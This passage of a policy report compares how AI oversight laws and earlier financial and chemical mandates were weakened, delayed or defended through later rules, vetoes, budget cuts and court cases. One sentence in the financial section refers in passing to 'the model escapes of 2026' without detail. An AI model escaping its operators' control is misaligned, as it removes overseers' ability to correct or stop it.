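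Another IAPP article is harsher, arguing that the government set out to neutralise the law by delaying its consequences and narrowing its reach. It quotes official documents that promise an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". It also criticises the renaming of the National AI Committee as the National AI Strategy Committee, which it reads as a shift from oversight to economic growth. This last point is weaker because the law firm Cooley (2026) describes the committee as a body chaired by the president to oversee national policy, so it was never much of a watchdog.

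South Korea's AI Safety Institute has a firmer legal footing than CAISI. It opened in November 2024 within a state-funded research institute, and a month later the Assembly gave it a legal basis in the Act. It oversees assessments of safety and trustworthiness, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The Act allows but does not require the science minister to run the institute. The decree can specify how the institute operates but cannot repeal the article that provides for it. A hostile minister would find it easier to cut the institute's funding and work than to abolish it.

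### Who writes, who can stop it, and what the public can see

| | Who writes the text | Who can block or change it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's privacy rules | The agency's board | The Office of Administrative Law, and courts | Each formal draft, the comments and the reasons for changes |
| SB 53's definitions | The legislature, with advice from a department | Either chamber or the governor | Bills and recorded votes |
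| The RAISE Act | The legislature, on terms agreed with the governor | The governor, before signing | The memorandum and the amending bills, but not the bargaining |
| Federal agencies' rules | The agency | The White House, courts, and Congress together with the president | Drafts, comments and changes made at the White House's request |
| CAISI's name and mission | The Commerce Secretary | The president, or Congress by passing a law | The announcement |
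| South Korea's decree | The science ministry | The cabinet, the president and courts | The draft, during a 40-day comment period |

California's privacy agency was among the most open of these rule-makers, yet its rules lost most of their reach. Its openness let outsiders establish exactly which words had changed and how many firms the rules no longer covered, but did not reveal what the governor's office had been asking of the agency's staff for a year.

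The column on blocking also leaves out Newsom because he had no formal power to block anything. A list of veto points based on California's statutes would therefore have missed one of the most influential people in the case.

Because SB 53 leaves less to officials, its definitions are the best protected against quiet changes but also the hardest to keep up to date. New York and South Korea left more to officials and so accepted a greater risk of quiet changes. New York's officials have their own office and rulemaking power, which they could use to demand more of AI companies than the legislature did. South Korea's ministry has so far used its discretion mainly to be lenient with companies.

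## What happened to technical mandates in financial regulation

AI laws are too new to show what happens to a technical mandate over ten or fifteen years. Financial regulation has a longer record, because the United States and the EU rewrote much of it after the 2008 crisis and left many details to later rules. Since then, American regulators have moved a numerical threshold, both Trump administrations have shrunk a research office, the European Parliament has vetoed a delegated act, and the European Commission has postponed rules it had the power to adopt. All of these have counterparts in AI oversight.

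### The threshold for swap dealers

A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something such as an interest rate or the price of oil. Unregulated swaps played a major role in the 2008 crisis, so in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 Congress required firms that deal in them to register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a federal agency. Registered dealers must manage their risks, collect collateral, keep detailed records and follow rules on how they treat customers. Congress also told the CFTC to exempt firms that do only a "de minimis" (negligible) amount of dealing, and let the agency set the threshold.

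In December 2010 the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, proposed to exempt firms whose yearly dealing had a notional amount of up to $100 million. The notional amount is the sum used to calculate payments, and is usually far larger than the money that changes hands. The proposal also limited exempt firms to 15 customers and 20 transactions a year. The agencies received about 968 comment letters and took part in 114 meetings with market participants before adopting the final rule in April 2012, according to the lawyer Ian Cuillerier. They dropped the limits on customers and transactions and raised the threshold to $3 billion, or $8 billion during a phase-in period.

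The phase-in was due to end on 31 December 2017, when the threshold would fall from $8 billion to $3 billion unless the CFTC decided otherwise. The agency postponed that date twice, by a year each time, and in November 2018 made the $8 billion threshold permanent (CFTC, *De Minimis Exception to the Swap Dealer Definition*, 2018).

| Yearly dealing | Status | Firms that would have to register |
|---|---|---|
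| $100 million | Proposed in 2010 | About 300 (2012 estimate) |
| $3 billion | Adopted in 2012, never applied | 121 |
| $8 billion | Applied since 2012, permanent since 2018 | 108 (125 in the 2012 estimate) |
| $20 billion | Considered in 2018 | 93 |
| $100 billion | Considered in 2018 | 72 |

The 2012 estimates are the CFTC's, as reported by Pam Brown, who works for a firm that advises swap users and who welcomed the higher threshold. The CFTC produced the other figures by applying each threshold to 2017 trading. Only 100 firms had actually registered by the end of that year. The 2017 counts leave out commodity swaps, such as contracts on oil or grain, because the agency could not work out their notional amounts. The two sets of figures are therefore only roughly comparable, but raising the threshold from $100 million to $8 billion clearly exempted far more firms than choosing $8 billion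 over $3 billion did.

The 2018 dispute was about the smaller change, lowering the threshold to $3 billion. This would have brought in 13 more firms, ten of them banks or their affiliates. Registered dealers would have covered another $19 billion of swaps in a $221 trillion market, raising their share from 99.95% to 99.96%. The effect on customers would have been larger. Another 680 market participants would have traded with at least one registered dealer, raising the share who did so from 88.8% to 90.75%.

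Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, argued that the percentages were misleading and that protecting hundreds more customers was a real gain. The CFTC replied that the gain was small next to the cost. SVB Financial Group, a bank holding company, had estimated that registering would cost $8 million to $10 million, plus $2 million a year. Small dealers might leave the business rather than register, and their customers would then depend on the largest banks. Both sides could appeal to the law's aims, since a regulator would look at trading volume to judge the stability of the whole market and at the number of unprotected customers to judge customer protection.

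The case for an $8 billion threshold was weakest for commodity swaps. Registered dealers took part in only 86% of those transactions, compared with more than 99% in the other categories. Of the 86 firms with ten or more commodity-swap counterparties, 42 had not registered. Six senators and the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform objected that the CFTC was setting a threshold for a market it could not measure. The CFTC answered that many of these firms were producers and merchants who dealt in swaps as a sideline. That may well be true, but without notional amounts the agency could not show how much dealing they did.

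The agencies had even less evidence in 2012, when they made the much bigger change. The CFTC had usable data on only one type of swap, a kind of insurance against defaults by groups of companies. The agencies arrived at $3 billion by multiplying an estimate of the domestic swap market by 0.001%, a ratio several commenters had suggested. They also ordered CFTC staff to study the threshold once trading data became available and to publish the results for comment. The staff's reports in 2015 and 2016 gave later commissioners much better evidence, but by then they were comparing other figures with the $8 billion already in use.

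CFTC commissioner O'Malia voted against the 2012 rule because its definition of a dealer could include manufacturers such as Caterpillar and John Deere, which use swaps to hedge their business risks. In *Statement of Dissent*, O'Malia (2012) argued that Congress had meant to leave such companies out, and cited letters from senators who had helped write the law. On this view, the regulators had extended oversight further than Congress intended, and the higher threshold was one of the measures that partly made up for it.

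The default rule lowering the threshold automatically to $3 billion failed because the CFTC had written it and could change it alone. Had Congress put the reduction in the Dodd-Frank Act, keeping the threshold at $8 billion would have taken a new law. But in December 2015, congressional negotiators told the CFTC, in a non-binding statement attached to a spending law, to set the threshold at $8 billion or more.

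The requirement to act jointly with the SEC was a more promising safeguard. In 2018 the CFTC also proposed to stop counting some categories of swaps towards the threshold, such as those that banks sell along with loans. Berkovitz (2018), in *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding the De Minimis Exception*, supported the $8 billion figure but objected that the CFTC could decide alone only how much dealing was negligible, and needed a joint rule with the SEC to decide which activities count as dealing. He estimated that the five categories under discussion made up more than half of the notional amount traded, and said the exception would "swallow the swap dealer definition".

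The CFTC left these changes out of the 2018 rule. Giancarlo (2018), *Statement of Chairman J. Christopher Giancarlo Regarding the Final Rule*, takes no position on whether they needed the SEC's agreement, and in 2019 the CFTC adopted the exclusion for bank loans on its own. A requirement that two agencies act together can therefore be weak if it doesn't clearly define which decisions they must make together.

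### Whose comments the regulators cited

The swap-dealer rule was one of nearly 400 that Dodd-Frank called for. In *Presence and Influence in Lobbying* (2019), Pamela Ban and Hye Young You identified more than 2,900 organisations that had lobbied Congress on the bill, the SEC on its share of the rules, or both, and checked which ones the SEC cited in the final rules. The SEC was more likely to cite organisations that had met its officials or hired its former employees. Among written comments, it cited those from trade associations and members of Congress more often than others.

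A citation is an imperfect sign of influence. The CFTC cited Better Markets many times in its 2018 rule, mostly to explain why it disagreed. Organisations with enough money to send people to meetings may also write better comments. The study is still useful for AI rulemaking because it measured which commenters the agency felt it had to answer, which the number of comments doesn't show.

### The Office of Financial Research

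The Office of Financial Research (OFR) resembles an AI safety institute more than any other body that Dodd-Frank created. It collects and standardises financial data and looks for risks that spread between institutions. Its main client is the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of the heads of the financial regulators. It cannot order a bank to do anything except hand over data.

Congress designed the Office of Financial Research to be fairly independent. Although the office sits inside the Treasury, the president appoints its director for six years with the Senate's consent. The largest financial firms pay for it through fees, as Brookings' *What is the Office of Financial Research* explains, so it does not depend on Congress for its yearly budget. However, the Treasury secretary sets those fees with the approval of the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which the secretary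 chairs.

In January 2018 the first Trump administration told staff at the Office of Financial Research that it planned to cut jobs and reduce the office's budget by 25%, to around $76 million, according to Mortgage Professional America. In August it notified about 40 employees that they would lose their jobs, according to Raw Story's *Trump administration cuts dozens of staff at financial markets watchdog* (2018). Later administrations could reverse these cuts, and by 2024 the U.S. Treasury was funding 162 full-time posts at the office with a budget of $119.1 million.

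The second Trump administration made deeper cuts. The workforce halved in 2025, and the Treasury planned to cut it by a further 30% in 2026, according to CFO Brew's *Treasury plans staff cuts at office that analyzes financial system risks* (2026). Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis* (2026) put the total loss since January 2025 at about 64%. The Treasury's plans show 196 posts for 2025 and 72 for 2026.

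The budget fell more slowly, from $110.7 million in 2025 to $85.5 million in 2026, partly because the 2026 figure included $23.5 million that the U.S. Treasury expected to spend on one-time costs such as severance pay. Without those costs, the estimate for 2027 drops to $62.0 million, 44% less than in 2025.

The law did not change. Senator Ted Cruz introduced bills against the office in 2019, 2021 and 2023, but none passed. In 2025 Senate Republicans tried to cut its funding through a budget bill, but the Senate parliamentarian ruled that the provision could not pass by simple majority. The Treasury then achieved much of the same result through personnel decisions. The Treasury's 2027 budget request still lists the office's main activities as collecting data, doing research and monitoring risk.

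The Treasury presents the cuts as a gain in efficiency, and some of the office's work may overlap with that of the many economists at the Federal Reserve and other regulators. But nobody else has a strong reason to do much of what the office does, such as promoting legal entity identifiers, the standard codes that show which company is on each side of a trade. The CFTC used these codes in its 2018 analysis to work out who had traded with whom, and it could not match 1,780 invalid ones. If fewer people maintain such standards, the damage may first appear years later in another agency's figures.

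The fees protected the OFR from Congress, but the main danger came from elsewhere. Proposals to give AI bodies their own income could have the same weakness. A levy on AI companies would free the EU's AI Office from yearly budget negotiations, but it would not protect evaluators' posts if the Commission still decided how many to hire.

### The PRIIPs veto

The EU's 2014 regulation on packaged retail and insurance-based investment products (PRIIPs) requires sellers to give ordinary savers a short, standard document about each product. The document must be "accurate, fair, clear and not misleading". Legislators left its content to a delegated act, which the Commission adopted on 30 June 2016. The act included formulas for showing how an investment might perform.

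On 14 September 2016 the European Parliament vetoed the delegated act on key information documents by 602 votes to 4, with 12 abstentions. Parliament's *Presentation, content, review and revision of key information documents* (2016) explains why. For some products that had regularly lost money over the recommended minimum holding period, the act's formulas showed no loss even in the adverse scenario, so a saver reading the document could have concluded that losing money was impossible. Parliament also wanted better guidance on the warning that a product may be difficult to understand, according to Orrick's *European Parliament Announces Decision to Reject Delegated Resolution of RTS*.

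This was an unusually favourable case for a veto. The flaw was serious and easy to explain, and the industry supported the veto. EFAMA (2016), the European fund managers' association, welcomed the vote and Parliament's call to postpone the regulation, as did the insurers' federation, Insurance Europe (EUbusiness, 2016). Such a veto was still unprecedented in financial markets, according to JWG's *KID Sent to the Naughty Corner*.

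A veto leaves a law without the technical rules meant to fill in its details. After the European Parliament rejected the rules for PRIIPs, the main law was still due to apply from 31 December 2016, which FE fundinfo's *So the PRIIPs RTS have been rejected* called a "bizarre situation". Investors' representatives feared that legislators would respond by delaying the law, and European Investors' *EP rejects technical rules on KID for PRIIPs* (2016) described a possible postponement as "a real slap in the face for investor protection". Parliament and the Council later postponed the law by a year, to January 2018.

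In the second version, adopted in March 2017, the Commission added a stress scenario to the original three to show how a product might perform in extreme markets. It also clarified when sellers must warn that a product is hard to understand. But it still based the forecasts largely on recent returns. After several years of rising markets, the forecasts made many products look better than they were, and the Commission had to change the method again, with effect from 2023. Parliament had found a real fault but could not rewrite the formula itself, and those who did fixed the symptom Parliament had complained about rather than the cause.

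If the Commission raised the AI Act's compute threshold by delegated act, Parliament would probably find it harder to gather a majority to reject the change. Members would be objecting to a larger number rather than a document with an obvious error, and the companies would favor the increase. Rejection would be less likely to leave a gap, though, because the existing threshold would stay in force.

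### Drafts the Commission must explain changing

The Commission did not design the PRIIPs formulas alone. The EU has three supervisory authorities for finance, one each for banking, for insurance and pensions, and for securities markets. Many financial laws require them to draft the technical standards, which the Commission then adopts as delegated acts. Article 10 of the authorities' founding regulations sets out what happens:

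1. The authority consults the public, analyses costs and benefits, and votes on a draft. The voters are the heads of the national supervisors, who need a qualified majority.
2. The Commission receives the draft, forwards it to Parliament and the Council, and has three months to decide whether to adopt it.
3. If the Commission wants to reject or change the draft, it must send it back with its reasons and give Parliament and the Council a copy.
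4. The authority has six weeks to submit an amended draft as a formal opinion.
5. If the authority does not make the changes the Commission wanted, the Commission can adopt the standard with its own changes or reject it.

The Commission has the final say, but it cannot overrule the authority quietly. Parliament or the Council can also invite the responsible commissioner and the head of the authority to explain their differences to a committee. The AI Act offers much less. No outside experts draft the Commission's rules under that Act, so none were entitled to its reasons when it changed the rules on model evaluations.

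However, Article 10 applies to one draft at a time, so it is less useful when the Commission postpones many rules at once. The Commission did this on 1 October 2025 in a letter to the three authorities and the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority. Between 2019 and 2024, legislators had given it about 430 powers to adopt secondary rules on finance. According to CMS's *Commission letter on de-prioritisation of financial services level 2*, the Commission judged 115 of them, or 27%, non-essential and said it would not use them before 1 October 2027.

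The Commission used "non-essential" to claim that the main laws could work without these rules, whereas the treaty meaning of the word covers every delegated act. The Commission's claim is sometimes doubtful. RegTech Analyst's *EU delays CSRD sustainability rules for non-EU firms* reports that the list includes the sustainability reporting standards for companies from outside the EU. A company can be legally required to report without knowing in what form, as AI companies are with their models' energy use.

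The European Commission's *De-prioritisation of Level 2 acts in financial services legislation* (2025) gives as its reasons the cost and complexity for companies and the effort legislators spend scrutinising so many acts. The second reason has merit, because a Parliament that receives hundreds of technical acts cannot read them all closely, and the PRIIPs veto depended on somebody noticing what a formula did.

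Some of the 115 powers have legal deadlines, and the Commission will ask legislators to amend or repeal those powers when they next revise the law. It consulted Parliament and the Council before sending the letter, which gave the two institutions best placed to sue over a missed deadline a chance to object. It also published the letter and a list of the powers, whereas it kept its ranking of AI Act rules internal.

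### How far the comparison with AI carries

The OFR is probably a better guide to the AI Office, which opened in 2024 and has only a few dozen evaluators, than the CFTC or the SEC. The CFTC is about half a century old and the SEC is older, and both already had inspectors, lawyers and established relations with the firms they supervised when Congress gave them new work in 2010. CFTC staff could spend several years combining data from four repositories before the commissioners voted. Firms notice when the CFTC is slow because they need its registration to deal in swaps above the threshold, but few would notice a staff shortage at an office that studies risk.

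Notional amounts are also easier to work with than anything AI regulators measure. The CFTC could calculate that a lower threshold would add 13 firms and $19 billion of swaps. The AI Office can count the models trained with more than 10^25 operations if companies report them honestly, but nobody can calculate what share of systemic risk those models carry. This is a difference of degree, since bankers complained that notional amounts do not measure risk either and suggested using the collateral that traders post. For commodity swaps, where even the notional amounts were missing, the CFTC kept its existing threshold. Regulators who cannot measure the effect of changing a threshold have a strong reason to leave it alone, which favoured the looser number in the US and favours 10^25 in the EU, where that threshold grows stricter over time.

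Finally, financial regulators could point to a disaster. When the CFTC weighed costs and benefits in 2012, Better Markets cited estimates that the 2008 crisis had cost the world between $60 trillion and $200 trillion in lost output. The agencies still raised their proposed threshold eightyfold. Supporters of strict AI rules have no comparable figure to set against companies' compliance costs, even after the model escapes of 2026. Memory of a crisis also fades. Congress created the OFR to help prevent the next crisis, yet its first layoffs came eight years later.

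## What happened to technical mandates in chemical regulation

The swap-dealer dispute was about which firms a regulator supervises, and the OFR mainly lost staff. In chemical regulation, later rules have affected the technical work more directly by determining which evidence scientists may use. Governments, companies and campaigners have also gone to court more often, so judges have had to decide how far officials can rely on their experts.

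Chemical laws usually have a scientific body assess how dangerous a substance is and a political body decide what to do about it. In the EU, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) has one committee that assesses risks and another that weighs costs, benefits and alternatives. They give opinions, and the Commission decides, usually after member states have voted. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does both jobs, but the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) separates them. EPA must first judge, without considering costs, whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk. It considers costs only when it writes the rule restricting the chemical. The AI Act divides work between the scientific panel and the AI Office in a similar way.

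### A definition almost five years late

Endocrine disruptors are chemicals that interfere with hormones, which can damage health. EU legislators decided that these substances should normally stay off the market, for pesticides in 2009 and for biocides (products such as disinfectants and rat poison) in 2012. They left the Commission to write the scientific criteria for identifying them. The Commission had to adopt the biocide criteria by delegated act by 13 December 2013 and present draft criteria for pesticides by the following day.

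Until the criteria existed, a default rule in both laws required assessors to treat a substance as an endocrine disruptor if it met the EU's criteria both for a suspected carcinogen and for a suspected danger to reproduction. Because this test did not involve hormones, it could catch substances that cause both kinds of harm in some other way, and it missed hormone disruptors with no link to cancer.

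The Commission missed the date. Its environment department had drafted criteria by 2013, but industry, some toxicologists and other departments criticised them, and the Commission decided to study the economic impact first. Sweden sued in 2014, using a treaty procedure called an action for failure to act. Under this procedure, a government or EU institution must first formally call on the Commission to act, and can go to court if the Commission has not defined its position within two months. *Case T-521/14 Sweden v Commission* (Council of the European Union, 2016) records that Parliament, the Council and several governments supported Sweden.

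In *By failing to adopt measures concerning the specification of scientific criteria* (2015), the General Court of the European Union ruled on 16 December 2015 that the Commission had breached EU law. The judges found the deadline for adopting the criteria clear, precise and unconditional. They also found that the biocides law did not require an impact assessment, and that such a requirement would not have excused the delay. The Commission could base the criteria only on scientific data about hormones, independently of economic considerations. According to the Food Packaging Forum's *Sweden wins court case against European Commission*, a Commission representative replied that the criteria needed "solid scientific grounds" and were pioneering work at global level.

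That defence is weaker because the science was not the main obstacle. The World Health Organization had published a definition of endocrine disruptors in 2002 that required a harmful effect, a hormonal mechanism and a link between the two. In April 2016, 23 scientists with differing views met in Berlin and agreed on principles for identifying endocrine disruptors. The criteria the Commission eventually adopted follow the 2002 definition.

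The General Court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act, but such a ruling does not supply the missing rule, so the Commission still had to write it. The Commission presented drafts six months later, on 15 June 2016 (Scholz, 2017), and adopted the biocide criteria in September 2017, 21 months after the ruling. Roger (2017), in *Endocrine Disrupting Chemical Wars*, had warned that the court might need to step in again.

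### The pesticide veto

The pesticide criteria went through an older procedure, the regulatory procedure with scrutiny, in which Parliament also has a veto. The member states' committee endorsed the draft on 4 July 2017, according to European Sources Online's *Plenary session blocks Commission proposal exempting some pesticides*. The Council let it through on 25 September, according to PAN Europe's *EU's Efforts to regulate Endocrine Disruptors (EDCs)*. Three days later, Parliament's environment committee voted to object.

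Parliament vetoed the draft on 4 October 2017 by 389 votes to 235, with 70 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Identifying endocrine disruptors*. The veto received 13 more votes than the majority of all members it needed, which was then 376 of 751. The title of the European Parliament's minutes, *Objection to an implementing act* (2017), is misleading because the file's code, RPS, stands for the procedure with scrutiny.

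Parliament objected to an exemption for insecticides that kill by disrupting the hormones that make insects moult. When assessors decided whether such a substance was an endocrine disruptor, the draft told them to ignore its effects on other species in the same broad group of animals as the pest. That group includes bees, spiders and shrimps, so assessors could have been barred from using good evidence that a substance disrupted bees' hormones.

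There was a reasonable policy argument for the exemption. An insecticide that attacks moulting may be safer for people than one that attacks nerves, and a ban could push farmers towards worse products. Assessors would still have examined the danger to bees later. But a substance designed to disrupt hormones is an endocrine disruptor by any scientific definition, and whether to allow it anyway is a decision for legislators. Parliament argued that the Commission had exceeded its mandate, and its legal service agreed, according to the Food Packaging Forum's *Environment MEPs object EDC criteria* (2017).

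The Commission removed the exemption and adopted the revised criteria in April 2018, which applied from that autumn. The veto delayed the criteria by about six months but did not secure the other change that the environment committee wanted, a category of "suspected" endocrine disruptors for substances with incomplete evidence. The Commission created that category in a delegated act of December 2022, under the EU's general law on classifying and labelling chemicals. This secondary rule strengthened the scientists' mandate, although a label does not by itself remove a pesticide from the market.

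Because of the long dispute, assessors spent almost five years applying a default test that was a poor substitute for the property they were supposed to identify. The dispute also led the Commission to have several hundred substances screened under alternative definitions, partly to see how many products each definition would affect. That information is useful for deciding whether to ban a class of chemicals, but it cannot show which definition is scientifically correct.

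### What American scientists may count

Congress reformed TSCA in 2016. The new law requires EPA to evaluate chemicals already on the market under their "conditions of use", meaning the ways people make, use and dispose of them. It also gave the agency a year to set out its method in a rule. EPA adopted that rule in 2017, replaced it in 2024 and proposed a third version in 2025.

The first draft appeared on 19 January 2017, the last full day of the Obama administration. It would have required scientists to cover all known, intended and reasonably foreseeable uses of a chemical. In the final text of July 2017, the Trump administration claimed more freedom to choose which uses to assess. It also left out "legacy" uses, in which a product is still in place but no longer sold for that purpose, such as asbestos insulation in old buildings.

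In *Safer Chemicals, Healthy Families v. EPA* (November 2019), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit rejected the exclusion of legacy uses and the waste they produce, but upheld the exclusion of waste already disposed of. It declined to decide whether EPA had to judge a chemical as a whole or could judge each use separately, because it considered any harm from the separate approach speculative at that point.

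EPA published the next version of its rule on chemical risk evaluation in May 2024. *Procedures for Chemical Risk Evaluation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (EPA, 2024) presents the rule as a response to the wording of the law and to court decisions. Bergeson & Campbell (2024), a law firm, also cites the agency's experience with its first evaluations. EPA's proposal of 23 September 2025, which has the same title (EPA, 2025), would undo much of the 2024 rule.

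| | Uses the scientists assess | What EPA judges | Workers' protective equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 rule | Those EPA chooses, without legacy uses | Each use separately | No specific rule |
| After the 2019 ruling | Legacy uses included | Each use separately | No specific rule |
| 2024 rule | All uses | The chemical as a whole | EPA may not assume that workers wear it |
| 2025 proposal | EPA may leave out some uses and exposures | Each use separately | EPA considers information on whether workers wear it |

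How a rule treats protective equipment can reverse a finding. Under American workplace rules, a half-mask respirator should cut the amount of a chemical a worker inhales to a tenth. If scientists assume that everyone wears one, an exposure of nine times the safe limit falls below the limit in their calculation. EPA's evaluation of 1,3-butadiene, a chemical used to make rubber, follows the 2024 rule and does not count the effect of protective equipment. EPA intends to regulate 11 uses to protect workers, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Publishes Final Risk Evaluation for 1,3-Butadiene*. The firm expects the new framework rule to come out before EPA proposes those restrictions, so the method could change between the scientific finding and the decision that depends on it.

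Industry fairly points out that many factories provide respirators, and that an assessment which ignores them misdescribes those workplaces. The 2024 approach, which does not assume respirator use, better suits small workshops, where respirators may not fit or may go unused. Scientists could calculate the risk both ways and let the officials who write the restrictions choose between the results. A rule that dictates one assumption takes that choice away from the officials and hides it from anyone who reads only the conclusion.

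A less visible effect of judging each use separately is that when EPA finds that one use poses no unreasonable risk, states generally can't restrict that use. Under the whole-chemical approach, EPA makes a single finding of unreasonable risk for a substance with dozens of dangerous uses and a few harmless ones, then sorts out the harmless uses when it writes the restrictions.

EPA (2025) says its proposal would improve efficiency and responds to comments from the public and other federal agencies. Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Proposes Changes to TSCA Risk Evaluation Framework Rule* reports another reason, that parts of the 2024 rule may not match the best reading of the law. The efficiency argument has merit because a court order requires EPA to finish eleven evaluations in 2026, and by July it had finished one, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). But leaving a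 use out of an evaluation saves time only if EPA doesn't have to evaluate it later. EPA did not finish evaluating legacy asbestos until December 2024, and it now plans to propose restrictions by June 2027, more than a decade after Congress reformed the law.

The third version was behind schedule. Hatcher, Lee and Kendrick (2026), in *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition*, expected a final rule in April 2026, but by July the government was forecasting it for that month. A trade union's court challenge to the 2024 rule is on hold while EPA revises the rule. Beveridge & Diamond consider new lawsuits over the revised rule possible. If they are filed, EPA's scientists could be on their fourth method before a court has ruled on the second.

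EPA also chooses the outside scientists who review its work. In July 2026 it named 11 new members to its 23-member advisory committee on chemicals and kept 12, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Richard E. Engler, Ph.D. To Present On TSCA's Next Chapter* (2026). The law requires a mix of backgrounds, including industry, labour and public health. The turnover could be ordinary rotation, and the numbers alone don't show whether it changed the committee's outlook.

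### A ban that failed in court

EPA changed its method for judging the risk of methylene chloride, a solvent in paint strippers, between evaluating the chemical and restricting it. In June 2020, during President Trump's first term, the agency found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of the chemical's 53 uses (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*). Under President Biden, it replaced this with a finding on the chemical as a whole. In 2024 it banned 40 uses and allowed the other 13 under strict controls (Jones, 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*).

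Companies and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, challenged the rule. In May 2025, three weeks before the hearing, the second Trump administration told the court it would no longer defend two of EPA's legal positions (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent*, 2025). On 15 September 2026 the appeals court for the Fifth Circuit annulled both the rule and the finding of risk. The judges held that the risk assessment was arbitrary and did not meet the law's requirement to use the best available science (Bergeson, *The East Fork Decision*, 2026). EPA may not play down evidence in its files without a robust justification.

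EPA had already found a risk in most of the same uses under the earlier Trump administration, and the judges objected to the assessment itself, so the case was not simply a new administration abandoning its predecessor's science. Still, an agency that gives up part of its case makes it harder for its scientists' work to survive. The bans, phase-outs and exposure limits have all lapsed, and EPA has to start again.

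Courts have also held agency inaction to the same standard of evidence. EPA had restricted decaBDE, a flame retardant that persists in the environment, but left out waste water, recycled goods and sewage sludge. In May 2026, in *Yurok Tribe v. EPA*, the Ninth Circuit sent the rule back because EPA lacked substantial evidence for those omissions. Congress had also barred EPA from citing low exposure as a reason not to regulate decaBDE and similar persistent chemicals, which gave the judges clear statutory text to apply.

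### Lead chromates: an opinion is not enough

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, bans the use of certain very dangerous substances after a set date unless the Commission authorises it. If a company cannot show that the risk is adequately controlled, it must show that the benefits outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists. Two committees at the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) give opinions on each application.

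On 19 November 2013 DCC Maastricht applied to keep selling a yellow and a red lead chromate pigment, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Sweden* (2021). The pigments can cause cancer, and paint makers valued them for bright colours that last outdoors. The committees gave favourable opinions in December 2014. In September 2016 the Commission authorised the uses, but only where alternatives did not perform well enough, and it required users to report on those alternatives.

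Sweden challenged the Commission's authorisation in case T-837/16, and the General Court annulled it on 7 March 2019. *The European Court annulled an authorisation*, by the campaigning lawyers' group ClientEarth, mistakenly attributes the ruling to the higher Court of Justice. It also points out that many EU countries had stopped using such paints decades earlier. The Commission does not have to follow a committee's opinion, but if it does, it must check that the reasoning is complete, consistent and relevant. The conditions in the authorisation suggested that the Commission was still unsure whether alternatives were available, and the law did not let it authorise a substance while that doubt remained.

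The Commission appealed in case C-389/19 P. On 25 February 2021 the Court of Justice upheld the annulment Sweden had won but kept the authorisation in effect, so the company could go on selling the pigments until the Commission had decided again. The principle still had some value for companies that had already invested in safer products. In *The Court of Justice of the European Union supports Sweden* (2019), the Swedish Chemicals Agency had welcomed the first ruling for rewarding them.

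Parliament's use of the same argument had more effect in court than in its resolutions. Between 2015 and 2019 it objected to six draft authorisations. An open letter by Berthier and Bäckar, who work for campaign groups, marks two as already adopted. The Commission adopted a third, for uses of chromium trioxide, in December 2020. Parliament sued, and in April 2023 the Court of Justice largely annulled that authorisation (case C-144/21). Parliament had already identified the weaknesses in its non-binding objections.

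### Titanium dioxide: courts can also fault the experts

The lead chromates ruling made it harder for the Commission to rely on an expert opinion when permitting a substance. A later section of the same problem arose when the Commission tried to warn against titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paints, medicines and toys. In 2016 a French agency proposed classifying it as a carcinogen, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025). In 2017 ECHA's risk committee supported the weaker classification of suspected carcinogen when inhaled, which the Commission adopted for certain powders in 2019.

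The committee had relied heavily on a study in which rats developed lung tumours after breathing the dust. If rats inhale more dust than their lungs can clear, the overload may cause the tumours, which may then be weak evidence of the risk at lower doses. To check for overload, the committee calculated the volume of dust in the lungs using the density of single particles. But the particles stick together in clumps that contain gaps, so the same weight of dust fills more space, and the calculation could have understated the overload.

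Manufacturers and users of the pigment won in the General Court in November 2022. In February 2025, Advocate General Ćapeta, an adviser to the Court of Justice, recommended overturning that judgment, as described in Mondaq's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of TiO₂ classification*. The Court of Justice upheld it on 1 August 2025. The Commission lost because it had adopted an opinion that did not account for every relevant factor.

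EU judges may annul a decision for a manifest error, including ignoring a relevant fact, but they are not supposed to replace the experts' view with their own. Yet deciding whether clumping is relevant to a lung calculation takes scientific judgment. Bailleux argues that both courts criticised the science, while the Court of Justice relied on conceptual distinctions that reveal its reluctance to review it properly. The criticism is persuasive, but the alternative is not obviously better, because a company would have no remedy against a plain mistake if judges accepted any calculation that an expert committee endorsed.

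### How long decisions lag behind the science

The European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions, reported in October 2024 that the Commission took 14.5 months on average to prepare a draft decision on REACH authorisations after receiving ECHA's opinions. The law allows three months. Companies that apply in time can usually keep using the substance while they wait, so a slow decision works like a temporary permit.

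The US EPA must propose restrictions within a year of finding an unreasonable risk and finalise them within two. Readers can compare those deadlines with the agency's July 2026 forecasts using Beveridge & Diamond's list of unfinished rules.

| Chemical | Evaluation finished | Next step due | EPA's forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBCD, a flame retardant | September 2020 | Proposal, September 2021 | September 2026 | 5 years |
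| 1-Bromopropane, a solvent | August 2020 | Final rule, August 2022 | August 2026 | 4 years |
| N-methylpyrrolidone, a solvent | December 2020 | Final rule, December 2022 | July 2026 | 3 years 7 months |
| Pigment Violet 29 | January 2021 | Final rule, January 2023 | July 2026 | 3 years 6 months |
| Formaldehyde | December 2024 | Proposal, December 2025 | August 2026 | 8 months |

The law lets EPA extend these deadlines by up to two years in total, which would cover the formaldehyde delay but not the others. Part of the lag came from EPA revising its scientific findings on some of these chemicals in 2022. The Ombudsman's average and this table show that officials can leave a finding without effect for years without having to dispute it, but they don't show how often officials reject their scientists' conclusions.

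### What carries over to AI evaluation

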